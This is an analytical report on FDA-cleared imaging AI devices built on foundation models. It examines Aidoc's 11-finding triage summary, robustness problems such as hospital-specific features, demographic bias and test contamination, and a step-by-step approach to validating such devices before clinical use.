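A specificity of 80% may be tolerable for a product that looks for one condition, but a device that only just met that target on each of 11 independent findings would falsely flag 91% of clear scans. K252970 did much better than this, but a device with that false-flag rate would still have met the specificity target.

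### What the public summary leaves out

The summary gives no information about the data used to pretrain the foundation model, such as the number of scans, their dates, or the hospitals and countries they came from. Its only description of training is a general paragraph about labelled images, which is consistent with fine-tuning. Aidoc pretrained the model itself, so the company must have this information, and FDA may have seen it.

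There are also no results for patient outcomes, such as time to surgery, length of stay or deaths. This is normal for AI devices cleared by FDA. Abulibdeh and colleagues found very few that had been evaluated on such outcomes.

The summary also does not include a consecutive series, meaning a test on every eligible scan a hospital performed over some period. A consecutive series has the natural mix of disease, so it would show the real positive predictive value and number of false flags per scan. It would also include borderline cases that people may pass over when choosing scans for a test set. The summary gives no details of how Aidoc chose its scans beyond basic criteria such as patient age and CT slice thickness. According to the summary, the scans without a given finding included some from patients with other diseases, which makes the test harder than one that compares against healthy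 people.

Aidoc calculated positive predictive values but left them out of the summary, although it had published one for the predicate device. The predicate's file, which FDA released in 2025, gives a positive predictive value of 24.7% for aortic dissection. In that test, the software flagged about 212 scans and was right about roughly 190 of them (90%), so Aidoc must have calculated the lower figure for a more realistic rate of disease. The published numbers imply a rate of about 2.5%. Hospitals would have learned much more from a similar figure for each of the 11 findings than they can from the AUCs.

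The summary gives the sex of patients and the make of scanner for each set of scans, but no accuracy figures for these groups. The overall results do limit how low sensitivity could be for women. The software missed nine of 150 obstructing kidney stones, and 55 of the 150 patients were women. If all nine misses had been in women, sensitivity for women would be 84%, well below the overall 94% but still above Aidoc's target. The summary has no data on ethnicity.

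The conclusion of the K252970 summary describes both the device and its predicate as software for incidental pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung that doctors weren't looking for), which neither detects. The same sentence appears in the predicate's file, so Aidoc probably copied it from an older submission, and the error suggests that nobody read the summary very closely. The error doesn't affect the test results, but these summaries are often the only evidence a hospital can see before it asks the maker for more.

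### Other cleared devices

Aidoc's second multi-finding device, K253578, followed in early 2026. FDA's *510(K) Summary* (2026) covers four findings: a collapsed lung, fluid around the heart, a large aortic aneurysm (a bulge in the artery) and a broken or dislocated shoulder. The study had the same design, with six sites and 280 scans per finding, or 772 different scans in total. The target was slightly stricter, requiring the lower end of the confidence interval for AUC to exceed 0.95. Sensitivity ranged from 94.8% to 97.8% and specificity from 95.9% to 99.3%.

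Multiplying the four specificities implies that about 11% of clear scans would get at least one false flag. If a hospital ran both Aidoc devices on the same scan of the chest and abdomen, the figure would be about 32% under the same assumptions. Neither file covers this combined use, because each submission is for one product.

In November 2025, FDA cleared a2z-Unified-Triage, a device from a2z Radiology AI that flags seven findings on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Innolitics' *Analysis of K252366 a2z-Unified-Triage* (2025) reports the figures from the public summary. The company took a different approach to testing, using the same 675 scans, from 643 patients at 12 sites, for all seven findings. Each finding was present in 11% to 17% of the scans. That is still far more often than a hospital would see, but it leaves at least 560 scans without each finding, compared with about 140 for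 Aidoc, so the estimates of specificity are more precise.

Some of a2z's figures are also lower. For free air in the abdomen, which can mean a perforated bowel, the balanced setting had a sensitivity of 89.3% and a specificity of 88.6%. If false flags for the seven findings are independent, multiplying the specificities (using the balanced setting wherever Innolitics lists one) implies at least one false flag on about 29% of clear scans, more than Aidoc's figure for 11 findings. The two companies chose their own scans, and one set may have been harder, so this doesn't show that Aidoc's software is better. Since a2z ran every finding on every scan, it could have counted the clear scans with a false flag directly, without assuming independence.

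The predicate for a2z was a product that examines head CT scans. FDA accepted it because both products are intended for triage, although they examine different body parts for different diseases. FDA also authorised a predetermined change control plan for a2z, which lets the maker make changes agreed in advance without a new submission. The plan covers improvements such as additional training data, but no new findings. K252970 has no such plan, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database.

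DeepHealth's Chest XRay, cleared in September 2026, detects and locates four groups of abnormality on chest X-rays, including lung nodules and air or fluid around the lungs. It is meant to help the radiologist interpret the image, not to triage cases. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that the product is built on a foundation model and that European customers already use the same underlying model on more than 2.8 million examinations a year. Heavy use is evidence that the software runs reliably, but only a study that checks its answers can show how accurate it is. Neither that article nor Hall's *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (2026) gives any test results. Such results matter more for this device than for a triage tool because a mark in the wrong place could lead a radiologist to the wrong diagnosis.

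ArteraAI Prostate is the only one of these devices that FDA authorised through the De Novo route, which involves no predicate. The device, authorised in July 2025, analyses digitised slides of prostate tissue. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026) notes that FDA's summary mentions "self-supervised learning", which is training without human labels, as in pretraining. This makes it likely that the device uses a foundation model, but it doesn't prove that ArteraAI adapted the same model to many tasks.

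None of these products generates free text. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service believed that FDA had not authorised any generative AI device.

### Why nobody knows how many there are

According to Innolitics, only two 510(k) summaries contained the words "foundation model" by 1 May 2026, both for Aidoc products. Using indirect evidence as well, Innolitics counted 14 devices built on foundation models: the two Aidoc products, four whose public files mention a related technique, and eight that it inferred from press releases, research papers or a broad range of findings.

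The figure of 14 has errors in both directions. One of the four qualified because its maker had switched to a vision transformer, but developers can also train that type of network from scratch for a single task. The eight include Paige Prostate, authorised in 2021, although Innolitics explains that this product predates Paige's foundation model and uses an older method. The list also omits K251406, Aidoc's aortic dissection product, which the K252970 summary describes as fine-tuned from a foundation model.

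K251406 shows that a device built on a foundation model can reach the market without its public file mentioning the model. Its predicate was K222329, an older Aidoc product for the same condition. The 2025 summary describes the two as identical in most respects, differing mainly in "changes in algorithm training process" and in performance. It describes both as an AI algorithm "with database of images". Eight months later, Aidoc disclosed in the K252970 file that K251406 came from a foundation model. Aidoc therefore probably moved to a foundation model between K222329 and K251406, but readers of the files at the time would have seen only a change in training.

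Innolitics, which prepares FDA submissions for clients, thinks makers deliberately choose familiar wording to make equivalence easier to show and to reveal less to competitors. This is plausible, but it is still a guess about motives. A company might also leave out the term "foundation model" simply because FDA doesn't require it in a public summary.

In July 2025, FDA said on its web page listing AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that it would "explore methods to identify and tag" devices that incorporate foundation models, and it encouraged makers to put the relevant information in their summaries. FDA apparently hasn't started tagging, because IntuitionLabs' *FDA's AI Medical Device List* (2025), updated in October 2026, still describes tagging as something FDA will explore. DeepHealth's device is too recent to be on FDA's list, whose September 2026 version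 covers decisions only up to 29 June, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

Even if FDA begins tagging devices built on foundation models, it might miss some. FDA builds the list mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and the same method would miss any foundation model that a maker calls "deep learning". FDA also explained tagging largely in terms of large language models, so a tag might not apply to an image-only model like Aidoc's. Until FDA settles this, hospitals have to ask the maker whether a device is built on a foundation model.

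### How this compares with single-task triage software

The FDA applies the same rules to triage software whether or not it uses a foundation model. The rules require standalone testing and enough scans from important patient groups and scanner types, but include nothing specific to pretraining. The performance targets are also similar to those for earlier triage products, which Innolitics describes as typically 80% sensitivity and specificity, or an AUC above 0.95.

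K251406 makes a convenient comparison. It has a foundation model underneath, but Aidoc tested it in the way that makers test single-task software.

| | K251406 | K252970 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 1 | 11 |
| US sites | 5 | 6 |
| Different scans | 509 | 1,769 |
| Scans per finding | 509 | 280 |
| Share of scans with the finding | 40% | 50% to 55% |
| Sensitivity | 92.7% | 94.0% to 99.3% |
| Specificity | 92.8% | 95.7% to 99.3% |
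| Positive predictive value at a realistic rate of disease | 24.7% | Not published |

Both studies were retrospective, used three radiologists as the reference standard, and tested the devices on scans that differed from the training scans "in time or center". Neither measured any effect on patients or on how quickly radiologists opened scans.

The evidence for the 11-finding device is weaker for each finding. Aidoc tested a little over half as many scans per finding as the 509 for aortic dissection, and reused many of them across findings. The 1,769 different scans average about 160 per finding. Testing each finding separately made sense when each product detected only one, but for a product that detects 11, it doesn't measure the total number of false flags, which a radiologist would notice first.

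In other ways the newer evidence is stronger. The accuracy figures are higher, and Aidoc added an AUC target that the dissection study didn't have. The newer study also included scans taken without contrast dye, which the dissection product doesn't accept. Both studies excluded only scans that didn't show enough of the body. Aidoc's earlier test of K222329 had also excluded scans with severe metal artefacts, such as streaks from implants. Hospitals have to read those scans too, so including them makes the test more realistic.

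The higher accuracy may have little to do with the foundation model. Aortic dissection and appendicitis are different problems, and Aidoc used different scans for each. Running K222329 and K251406 on the same scans would be a fairer test, since both detect aortic dissection and probably only one is built on a foundation model. Aidoc's 2025 summary compares how quickly the two products sent alerts but gives no accuracy figures for the older one.

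## What faults can a device inherit from its foundation model?

A device built on an existing encoder may inherit faults from the encoder's pretraining. The encoder's features may carry information about the hospital as well as the disease, and they may work less well for some groups of patients. The encoder may also have been trained on the public images that the device maker plans to use for testing. If several companies use the same encoder, their products may fail on the same patients. Someone could also tamper with the pretraining data to plant a fault in later products. Researchers have measured the hospital problem in detail, but the case for shared failures still rests mostly on argument.

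### Hospital signatures

Pathology laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, often with visible results. Sample images in *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) show tissue from one Dutch hospital that is much more purple than the same type of tissue from another. Pretraining uses no labels that mark colour as irrelevant, so an encoder's features tend to capture colour as well as cell shape.

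This can lead to wrong diagnoses if disease is correlated with hospital in the maker's labelled images. If most of the cancer slides come from a specialist centre and most of the normal slides from a community hospital, a classifier could score well by recognising the specialist centre's stain, but it would then label cancers from the community hospital as normal. Conventional models have the same weakness. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) reports that Zech and colleagues found pneumonia classifiers relying partly on hospital-specific signs, and that DeGrave and colleagues found the same in COVID-19 classifiers.

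De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public pathology models on 2,000 small patches of tissue from five cancers (breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach). The patches came from five medical centres, each of which supplied at least three of the cancers. For each patch, the researchers found the 50 others with the most similar features, then divided the number with the same cancer by the number from the same centre. In this dataset, neighbours picked at random would give a ratio of about 1. Only Virchow2 scored higher, at 1.2, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A simple classifier trained on Phikon-v2's features identified the correct centre for 99.3% of patches but the correct cancer for only 83%.

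A classifier that can identify the hospital from the features may not use that information to make a diagnosis. De Jong and colleagues therefore examined the mistakes of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each patch the most common label among the stored patches most similar to it. If the hospital had no influence, about one in five of the neighbours that led to a wrong answer would come from the same hospital as the patch. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours came from the same hospital.

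This is good evidence that the hospital caused many of the errors, but the test was harsh because nearest-neighbour classification depends on overall similarity. A classifier trained on labels can give less weight to features that mainly reflect the hospital. The test also used a task for which nobody needs software, telling breast tissue from colon tissue.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, tested 20 models on a larger benchmark called PathoROB, with 28 tissue and disease classes from 34 medical centres. Its robustness index counts only the neighbours that can separate the two influences:

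$$RI = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

Here $SO$ is the number of neighbours with the same class but from another centre, and $OS$ is the number with another class but from the same centre. An index of 1 means that all of these neighbours match on biology rather than on centre, and 0.5 means that the two influences are equally strong. The 20 models scored from 0.463 to 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025).

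The journal version came out in June 2026. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind much of the work, reports that the features identified a patch's hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital it had learned to associate with healthy tissue. Aignostics, a company that sells pathology AI, helped develop PathoROB and now uses it to promote its own model. But the benchmark's data and code are public, so competitors can check the scores.

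The problem persists in newer encoders. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, trained simple classifiers to identify the source site of 6,756 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection. The AUC was 0.955 with features from an encoder called CONCH and 0.980 with those from TITAN, which summarises whole slides. These figures probably overstate the hospital's influence. Each TCGA site code stands for one institution and one cancer type, so a classifier can partly predict the code from the cancer type.

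Researchers disagree about which encoders are most robust. Kömen and colleagues found that models trained on more data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.692). *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) cites other studies in which features reflected the hospital and scanner more than the biology, however large the model or its training set. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* simulated different stains and tested many classifiers for a DNA-repair defect in tumours. It found UNI2-h and H-Optimus-1 more robust than Virchow2, the reverse of earlier reports. A classifier built on CTransPath, one of the less robust encoders, still ranked in the top three for both accuracy and robustness. A device maker's training of the classifier can therefore compensate for a weak encoder, and a good encoder score doesn't guarantee a robust device.

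A device can also behave differently at a new hospital without any drop in AUC. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers scanned the same slides on different machines. AUC stayed largely stable, but calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and the real frequency of disease, shifted. If a device flags every patient above a fixed score, such a shift changes which patients it flags, even when their ranking stays the same.

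### Attempts to remove the signature

The simplest fix is stain normalisation, which adjusts every image to a standard colour range. Batch correction removes systematic differences between hospitals from the model's features. Kömen and colleagues combined the two and reduced the errors, but accuracy still fell from one medical centre to another.

Robust fine-tuning changes the encoder itself. The most fully described version, SPECTRA, uses slides of the same tissue prepared with 13 staining protocols and scanned on seven machines. Each training step uses image patches of 900 tissue spots, with every spot shown under the same two combinations of stain and scanner. For each patch from one combination, the network has to find the same spot among the 900 patches from the other. Those 900 patches share a stain and a scanner, so the network can't use either to tell them apart and has to rely on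 the tissue.

SPECTRA trained small add-on modules for seven encoders and compared each encoder with and without its module. The last two columns show how often an encoder, given a spot in one stain, found the same spot in another stain among 256 candidates. These tests used combinations of stain and scanner that were absent from the training data.

| Encoder | Robustness index before | After | Correct matches before | After |
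|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.836 | 69.6% | 89.7% |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 | 0.888 | 68.2% | 91.2% |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.907 | 76.1% | 91.3% |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.908 | 56.0% | 88.3% |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 | 0.906 | 83.0% | 91.5% |
| Virchow | 0.815 | 0.890 | 59.7% | 93.1% |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.909 | 69.6% | 90.3% |

The weakest encoders improved most, and nearly all the encoders ended at about 0.9. The team used PathoROB to decide which version of each encoder to keep, so the "after" scores are somewhat inflated. The matching test is more independent, although it used the same pieces of tissue as the training.

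The benefit to patients is less clear. On PathoROB's own patches, accuracy changed by only −0.5 to +0.3 percentage points. Average AUC on 38 separate slide-classification tasks rose for all seven encoders, which suggests that the method didn't discard useful biological information. But calibration got worse for several of them, so a maker that adopted the method would have to recheck its cut-offs.

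Two other papers report similar results in less detail. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot et al., 2026) reports better robustness and accuracy after fine-tuning ten encoders. But according to the SPECTRA team, as of September 2026 the paper didn't describe the training method, so others couldn't repeat it. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features* (2026), Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues also used a small add-on and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information, but they claim only that the features "may" be more robust across hospitals.

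### Unequal accuracy between patient groups

An encoder may perform poorly for a group of patients because few of its pretraining images came from that group. It may also repeat doctors' mistakes. If radiologists tended to overlook a disease in young women, a model trained to match X-rays with their reports could overlook it too. Genomic models have a related problem with patients whose ancestry is poorly represented in the data.

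Glocker and colleagues reported bias by sex and race in a chest X-ray foundation model in 2023. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a broader study, mainly of CheXzero, a model trained to match X-rays from a Boston hospital to their written reports, without separate diagnostic labels. The researchers prompted CheXzero with pairs of statements such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", and tested it on five X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

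On 666 X-rays from Stanford, CheXzero was about as accurate as three radiologists or better, with AUCs of 0.917 to 0.938 for three findings. But its performance differed more between patient groups than the radiologists' did. The model more often missed disease in women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40, and did particularly badly for Black women. In the Spanish collection, the share of missed cases differed between men and women by more than five percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. It differed by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 for 45 of the 48.

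The individual figures are less certain than they look. Black patients make up 5.4% of the full Stanford collection. If the test set has the same mix, it contains about 36 X-rays from Black patients, and only some of those show any given disease. The largest gap between men and women in the Spanish data, 24.1 points for multiple lung nodules, comes from 102 cases. A sample that small would normally give a margin of error of almost 20 points either way, yet the published interval is only 22.5 to 26.0. The consistent direction of the gaps across collections and diseases is more convincing than any single figure.

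The gaps also depend on the cut-off. Yang and colleagues used one cut-off for everyone, and the model tended to raise fewer false alarms in groups where it missed more disease. This suggests that it gave those groups lower scores overall. The pattern would arise even if the model ranked patients equally well within each group. A maker could narrow the gaps by setting a different cut-off for each group, but would then have to justify treating patients differently by age, sex or race.

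CheXzero's features also contain demographic information. A simple classifier using them identified women with an AUC of 0.92, people aged 18 to 40 with an AUC of 0.94, and Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. Three radiologists looking at the same 480 X-rays identified race little better than chance. As with hospital signatures, this information makes a shortcut possible but doesn't prove that the model used one.

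Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with a conventional model trained on labelled X-rays, which was about equally accurate overall. CheXzero had smaller gaps on held-out X-rays from the Boston collection, but the conventional model generally had smaller gaps on the four outside collections. The outside results matter more to a company selling to new hospitals, but they come from one pair of models, so they don't show whether foundation models in general are less fair than conventional ones. A device fine-tuned on labelled images may also behave differently from CheXzero used with prompts.

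### Contaminated tests

A test is contaminated if the model was trained on the test images, as in the EyePACS example, or on other images of the same patients. The model's features may then describe those images better than a new patient's, which would make the test score too high.

Pretraining on test images can affect a model's test results even if the model never saw the diagnoses. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) doesn't generally count pretraining on unlabelled test inputs as contamination, but expects it to improve performance. That definition may suit a researcher who wants the best answers on a fixed set of texts, but a device maker needs to know how accurate the product will be for future patients, whose images won't be in the pretraining data.

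Yang and colleagues may have tested CheXzero partly on its own training images. CheXzero learned from the Boston collection, and their analysis of healthy-looking X-rays in that collection included all 53,935 from patients over 80, so many of these were probably training images. The results from the other four collections don't have this problem.

In the most detailed audit in pathology, Zhang and colleagues matched patient codes between eight training sets and four public tests for models that answer questions about slides. All the patients in one widely used test were also in another group's training set. In a separate benchmark, 83.1% of the patients in the test half also appeared in the training half. Another team kept its training and test patients completely separate, but every test patient came from an institution that had also supplied training patients. Such a test can't reveal whether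 a model uses hospital-specific features as a shortcut, because the shortcut still works on patients from the same institutions. Aidoc's studies may have had the same limitation.

To estimate the effect on scores, Zhang and colleagues ran a published model on a test that included some patients it had seen before. It did better on those patients in all four comparisons, by 3.4 to 7.5 percentage points. The evidence is weaker than this consistency suggests, because the comparisons share some cases and include few unseen patients. In the largest comparison, the model got 65.9% of 325 items right for patients it had seen and 62.1% of 58 items right for those it hadn't. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference is −10 to +17 points.

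That model had also seen text about the patients during training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of unlabelled pretraining. A study of everyday photographs, *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025), found that a pretrained model scored about 14 points higher on images that had leaked into its training data, including near-copies. Leaked images may be unusual in other ways, though. In another part of the study, a conventional model was 30% accurate on leaked images and 80% accurate on the full dataset. Contamination can happen, but its usual effect on an imaging device's score is still poorly known.

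A device maker often can't rule out that patients in its test data were also in the foundation model's training data. The upstream developer may not say which images it used, and the weights the maker receives don't list them. Public collections remove names, so one patient can appear in two collections under different codes. Many pathology datasets consist of small patches with no patient code at all.

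It is also difficult to check from the outside whether a model saw test data during pretraining. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) tried four detection methods on models that answer questions about medical images. Two of the methods gave the same warnings for BLIP-2, an older general-purpose model that had almost certainly never seen the tests, so those warnings were weak evidence of contamination. Another method searched 1.85 million published medical figures for images resembling the test images and flagged up to 19.8% of the images in one test. When the researchers inspected the 20 closest matches, nearly all were similar views of different patients.

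Some public test sets are less likely than others to have been included in a model's pretraining data. *CheXGenBench* (2025) argues that models trained on images from the open web are very unlikely to have seen the Boston X-rays, because researchers must sign an agreement to download them. That argument doesn't apply to medical encoders, whose developers are among the people who sign such agreements. A device maker can avoid most of the uncertainty by testing on private scans taken after the encoder's release. Even then, the pretraining data could include earlier scans of the same patients.

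### Shared failure

Products that use the same frozen encoder all receive the same features for a given scan. If the encoder produces nearly identical features for a small tumour and a harmless scar, no classifier built on those features can reliably separate the two, whichever company trained it. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that later training can reweight a frozen encoder's features but can't remove a confounder, such as a hospital signature, from them.

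Shared faults matter most when a hospital uses one product to check another. Say two products each miss 10% of cancers. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss about 1% of cancers. If they miss exactly the same cancers, the figure is 10%, and the second product adds no protection. A hospital might choose products from two companies to avoid this, without knowing that both contain the same encoder.

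No published study appears to have directly tested whether products built on the same encoder miss the same cases more often than products built on different encoders. Researchers would need to run several products of each kind on the same patients. The products with different encoders are needed for comparison because some tumours are hard for any software or doctor to see.

The indirect evidence is mixed. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* found that encoders trained on different patients captured complementary information. Combining predictions based on CONCH and Virchow2 beat the individual models in 55% of tasks. This suggests that products built on different encoders make partly different errors, as the shared-failure argument assumes, but it doesn't show how similar the errors of two products built on the same encoder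 would be. The good result from the classifier built on CTransPath suggests that those errors can differ a lot, depending on how each maker trains its part. Full fine-tuning could make them differ more because it changes the encoder's features.

Shared failure is therefore a reasonable worry, most of all for frozen encoders, but nobody can yet put a number on it.

### What pretraining improves

Makers accept these risks because pretraining helps, especially when labelled images are scarce. *Learning Representations with Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning for Histopathology Applications* (2021) compared classifiers on frozen, pretrained features with a network trained from scratch on breast and skin slides. Pretraining on pathology images improved accuracy, and the gain was largest when there were few labelled slides. For a rare disease, a maker may not realistically be able to collect enough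 labelled images to train a good network from scratch.

There is also evidence that pretrained models can work at new hospitals. CheXzero, trained on data from one hospital in Boston, reached an AUC of at least 0.7 for 48 findings on X-rays from Spain without any labelled examples of those findings, though an AUC of 0.7 is too low for many clinical uses. *Foundation models for radiology* (De Almeida, Cerdá Alberich and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of a network of European imaging projects. It concludes from earlier studies that foundation models typically perform well on outside datasets and need fewer labelled images. It also argues that bias and poor transparency remain, but affect foundation models less than conventional ones. Yang and colleagues' results on outside collections don't fit that last claim.

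Other reviewers are less optimistic. Muneer, Zhang and colleagues write in *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* (2025) that accuracy in classifying disease often falls significantly on outside data. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* says that encoders trained on slides from many laboratories should cope better with new stains and scanners, but cites an independent benchmark in which performance still varied noticeably between sites.

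These views are compatible if pretraining narrows the gap between hospitals without closing it. For a maker, the more useful comparison is with a network trained from scratch on the maker's own labelled images. That network can also learn hospital shortcuts, especially from a small collection of images from a few hospitals. But the maker knows which images went into it, and so has a better chance of tracing a fault.

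Most research on adapted models doesn't test them widely enough to show which choice is better for a given task. Of the 705 studies that Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed, 173 (24.5%) had confirmed independent validation on outside data. Only 10 reported on calibration or uncertainty, so very few could have detected the kind of shift that occurs when a hospital changes its scanner.

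## What should be tested before an imaging device is used on patients?

No single test would reveal an encoder that relies on clues about which hospital an image came from, a file format the software can't handle, and a radiologist who has stopped checking the software's answers. Makers and hospitals therefore test in steps, and later steps cost more and are closer to real care.

| Step | A failure it can catch |
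|---|---|
| 1. Fix the intended use | The maker tests one use and sells another |
| 2. List the hazards | Nobody measures an error that would harm patients |
| 3. Seal off a test set | Accuracy looks high because the developers tuned the model to the test scans |
| 4. Test at outside hospitals and in subgroups | The model relies on one hospital's scanner or stain, or does badly in one group of patients |
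| 5. Study readers with and without the device | Doctors accept wrong flags or ignore correct ones |
| 6. Run a silent trial | Scans go missing, arrive in the wrong format or get results too late |
| 7. Run a prospective or randomised study | The device is accurate but doesn't help patients |

Few products go through all seven, and most US radiology software reaches the market without the last two.

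### Intended use and hazards

The device's intended use should be defined first because it determines whose scans belong in the test. Early results can also narrow that use, as they did for EAGLE, a research model that uses ordinary stained slides of lung cancer to estimate whether the tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which makes it treatable with targeted drugs. Campanella, Kumar and colleagues built EAGLE by fine-tuning Prov-GigaPath, an open-source encoder, on 5,174 slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York (*Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, 2025).

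On another 1,742 slides from the same hospital, EAGLE's overall AUC was 0.847, but it was 0.90 for samples from the original lung tumour and only 0.75 for samples from places where the cancer had spread. The overall AUC alone would not have shown this difference, which led the team to focus on original tumours in its later trial on live patients.

Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, the maker then identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be, reduces the risks that are too high, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For reducing risks, the standard gives priority to safer design, then added safeguards, then warnings in the instructions.

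Take an invented product that flags bleeding on CT scans of the head so that a radiologist opens those scans sooner. Its hazards include:

- The software misses a bleed, and flagged scans jump ahead of it in the queue.
- A radiologist reads an unflagged scan less carefully.
- Frequent false flags lead radiologists to ignore the alerts.
- An alert arrives late or names the wrong patient.

An accuracy test on stored scans measures how often the software misses bleeds and raises false alarms, but not whether its alerts arrive or how radiologists respond.

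### A sealed test set

A sealed test set is a collection of scans that the developers can't see until the model and its cut-offs are final. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) calls for separate datasets for training, checking progress during development, and final verification. If developers check progress against the final set, they will gradually tune the model to it. With a foundation model, the test scans must also be kept out of the pretraining data, but a maker using someone else's encoder often can't confirm that they were.

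The reference standard needs as much care as the scans. Hawkins and colleagues cite a retinal study in which the same model's errors fell by 30% when three specialists resolved their disagreements together instead of taking a majority vote. Changing the labelling method can therefore shift a measured error rate more than many model improvements would.

The size of the test depends on how precise the answer has to be. If $p$ is the expected sensitivity and $d$ the acceptable margin of error, the number of diseased cases needed for a 95% confidence interval is roughly

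$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.95 \times 0.05}{0.03^2} \approx 203$$

A maker that expects its device to have 95% sensitivity and wants to estimate it to within 3 percentage points needs about 203 scans that show the disease. If 2% of a hospital's scans show it, collecting 203 takes about 10,000 consecutive scans. Halving the margin to 1.5 points would quadruple both numbers. Estimating sensitivity to within 3 points for men and women separately would take about 203 scans that show the disease for each sex.

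Makers therefore use enriched test sets, in which a far higher proportion of scans show disease than in a hospital. If half the scans show disease, 406 are enough. With three radiologists labelling every scan, this takes about 1,200 readings instead of 30,000.

Using fewer scans makes the estimate of specificity less precise. Suppose the device leaves 95% of the 203 disease-free scans unflagged. Its true specificity could be from about 92% to 98%, and at 2% prevalence its positive predictive value could be from 20% to 49%. The 10,000 consecutive scans would include nearly 10,000 without the disease, which would narrow the range for positive predictive value to 26% to 30%.

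A larger enriched set would fix the imprecision, but no formula can correct for leaving out borderline scans. Enrichment also affects reader studies, because radiologists who know that half the scans show disease may look harder than on an ordinary shift.

A sensible compromise is to take 203 diseased scans from the archive and add 1,000 consecutive scans from routine practice. The consecutive scans would allow specificity to be estimated to within about 1.4 percentage points on a natural mix of patients. Sensitivity would still be estimated mostly from the selected archive scans.

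### Devices with many findings

For a device that detects several findings, the rarest one determines how many consecutive scans the maker needs. If it appears on one scan in 500, collecting 203 examples takes about 100,000 scans. Makers of such devices have little choice but to measure sensitivity on enriched sets.

Testing for more findings also raises the chance of a misleading result. With 11 findings, as in K252970, a maker calculates 11 confidence intervals for sensitivity. Each has a 95% chance of containing the true value, but if the errors are independent, the chance that all 11 do is $0.95^{11}$, or 57%. To be 95% confident in the whole set, the maker has to widen each interval or use more scans. Keeping the 3-point margin would take about 425 diseased cases per finding, roughly twice as many as before.

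False flags are much easier to measure. The maker can test for every finding on the same 1,000 consecutive scans and count how many clear scans receive any flag. If about a quarter do, the estimate is accurate to within about 3 percentage points. Labelling takes the most effort, because radiologists have to check every scan for every finding.

### Other hospitals and patient groups

Campanella and colleagues tested EAGLE on slides from outside Memorial Sloan Kettering and reported an overall AUC of 0.870 on 1,484 slides. That total includes some slides from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York up to three times, because the team scanned them on three machines. The AUC was 0.860 on 519 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, 0.808 on 76 from Munich and 0.772 on 95 from Gothenburg. The Munich and Gothenburg samples are small, so chance may explain some of their lower AUCs.

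On the rescanned slides, EAGLE's AUC was nearly the same for all three scanners (0.870 to 0.884), but individual slides' scores again shifted. Scores from the Philips scanner had a correlation of about 0.83 with those from each of the other two.

In *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction*, Rakaee, Nassar and colleagues (2026) later tested EAGLE independently on slides from 2,098 patients. The AUC was 0.83 in 1,759 patients at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston and 0.81 in a European group of 339. But it was only 0.68 (confidence interval 0.55 to 0.78) among Asian patients at Dana-Farber, and 0.66 in 100 samples from the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

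The group of Asian patients was small, about 95 people, but the gap matters because about 63% of them had an EGFR mutation, compared with 25% of the Boston patients overall. Rakaee and colleagues simulated using EAGLE to decide who could skip a rapid genetic test, and found a sensitivity of 84%, a specificity of 99% and a negative predictive value (the share of negative results that are correct) of 95%. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same in a group where 63% have the mutation, the negative predictive value would be about 78%, so more than one in five negative results would be wrong. The lower AUC among Asian patients suggests that the real value could be lower still.

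Higher prevalence lowers the negative predictive value of any test. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, the rapid genetic test alone had a sensitivity of 91.8% and a specificity of 99.3%, which would give a negative predictive value of about 88% in the same higher-prevalence group. Even so, a hospital with many Asian patients would have good reason to check EAGLE locally before letting patients skip the rapid test.

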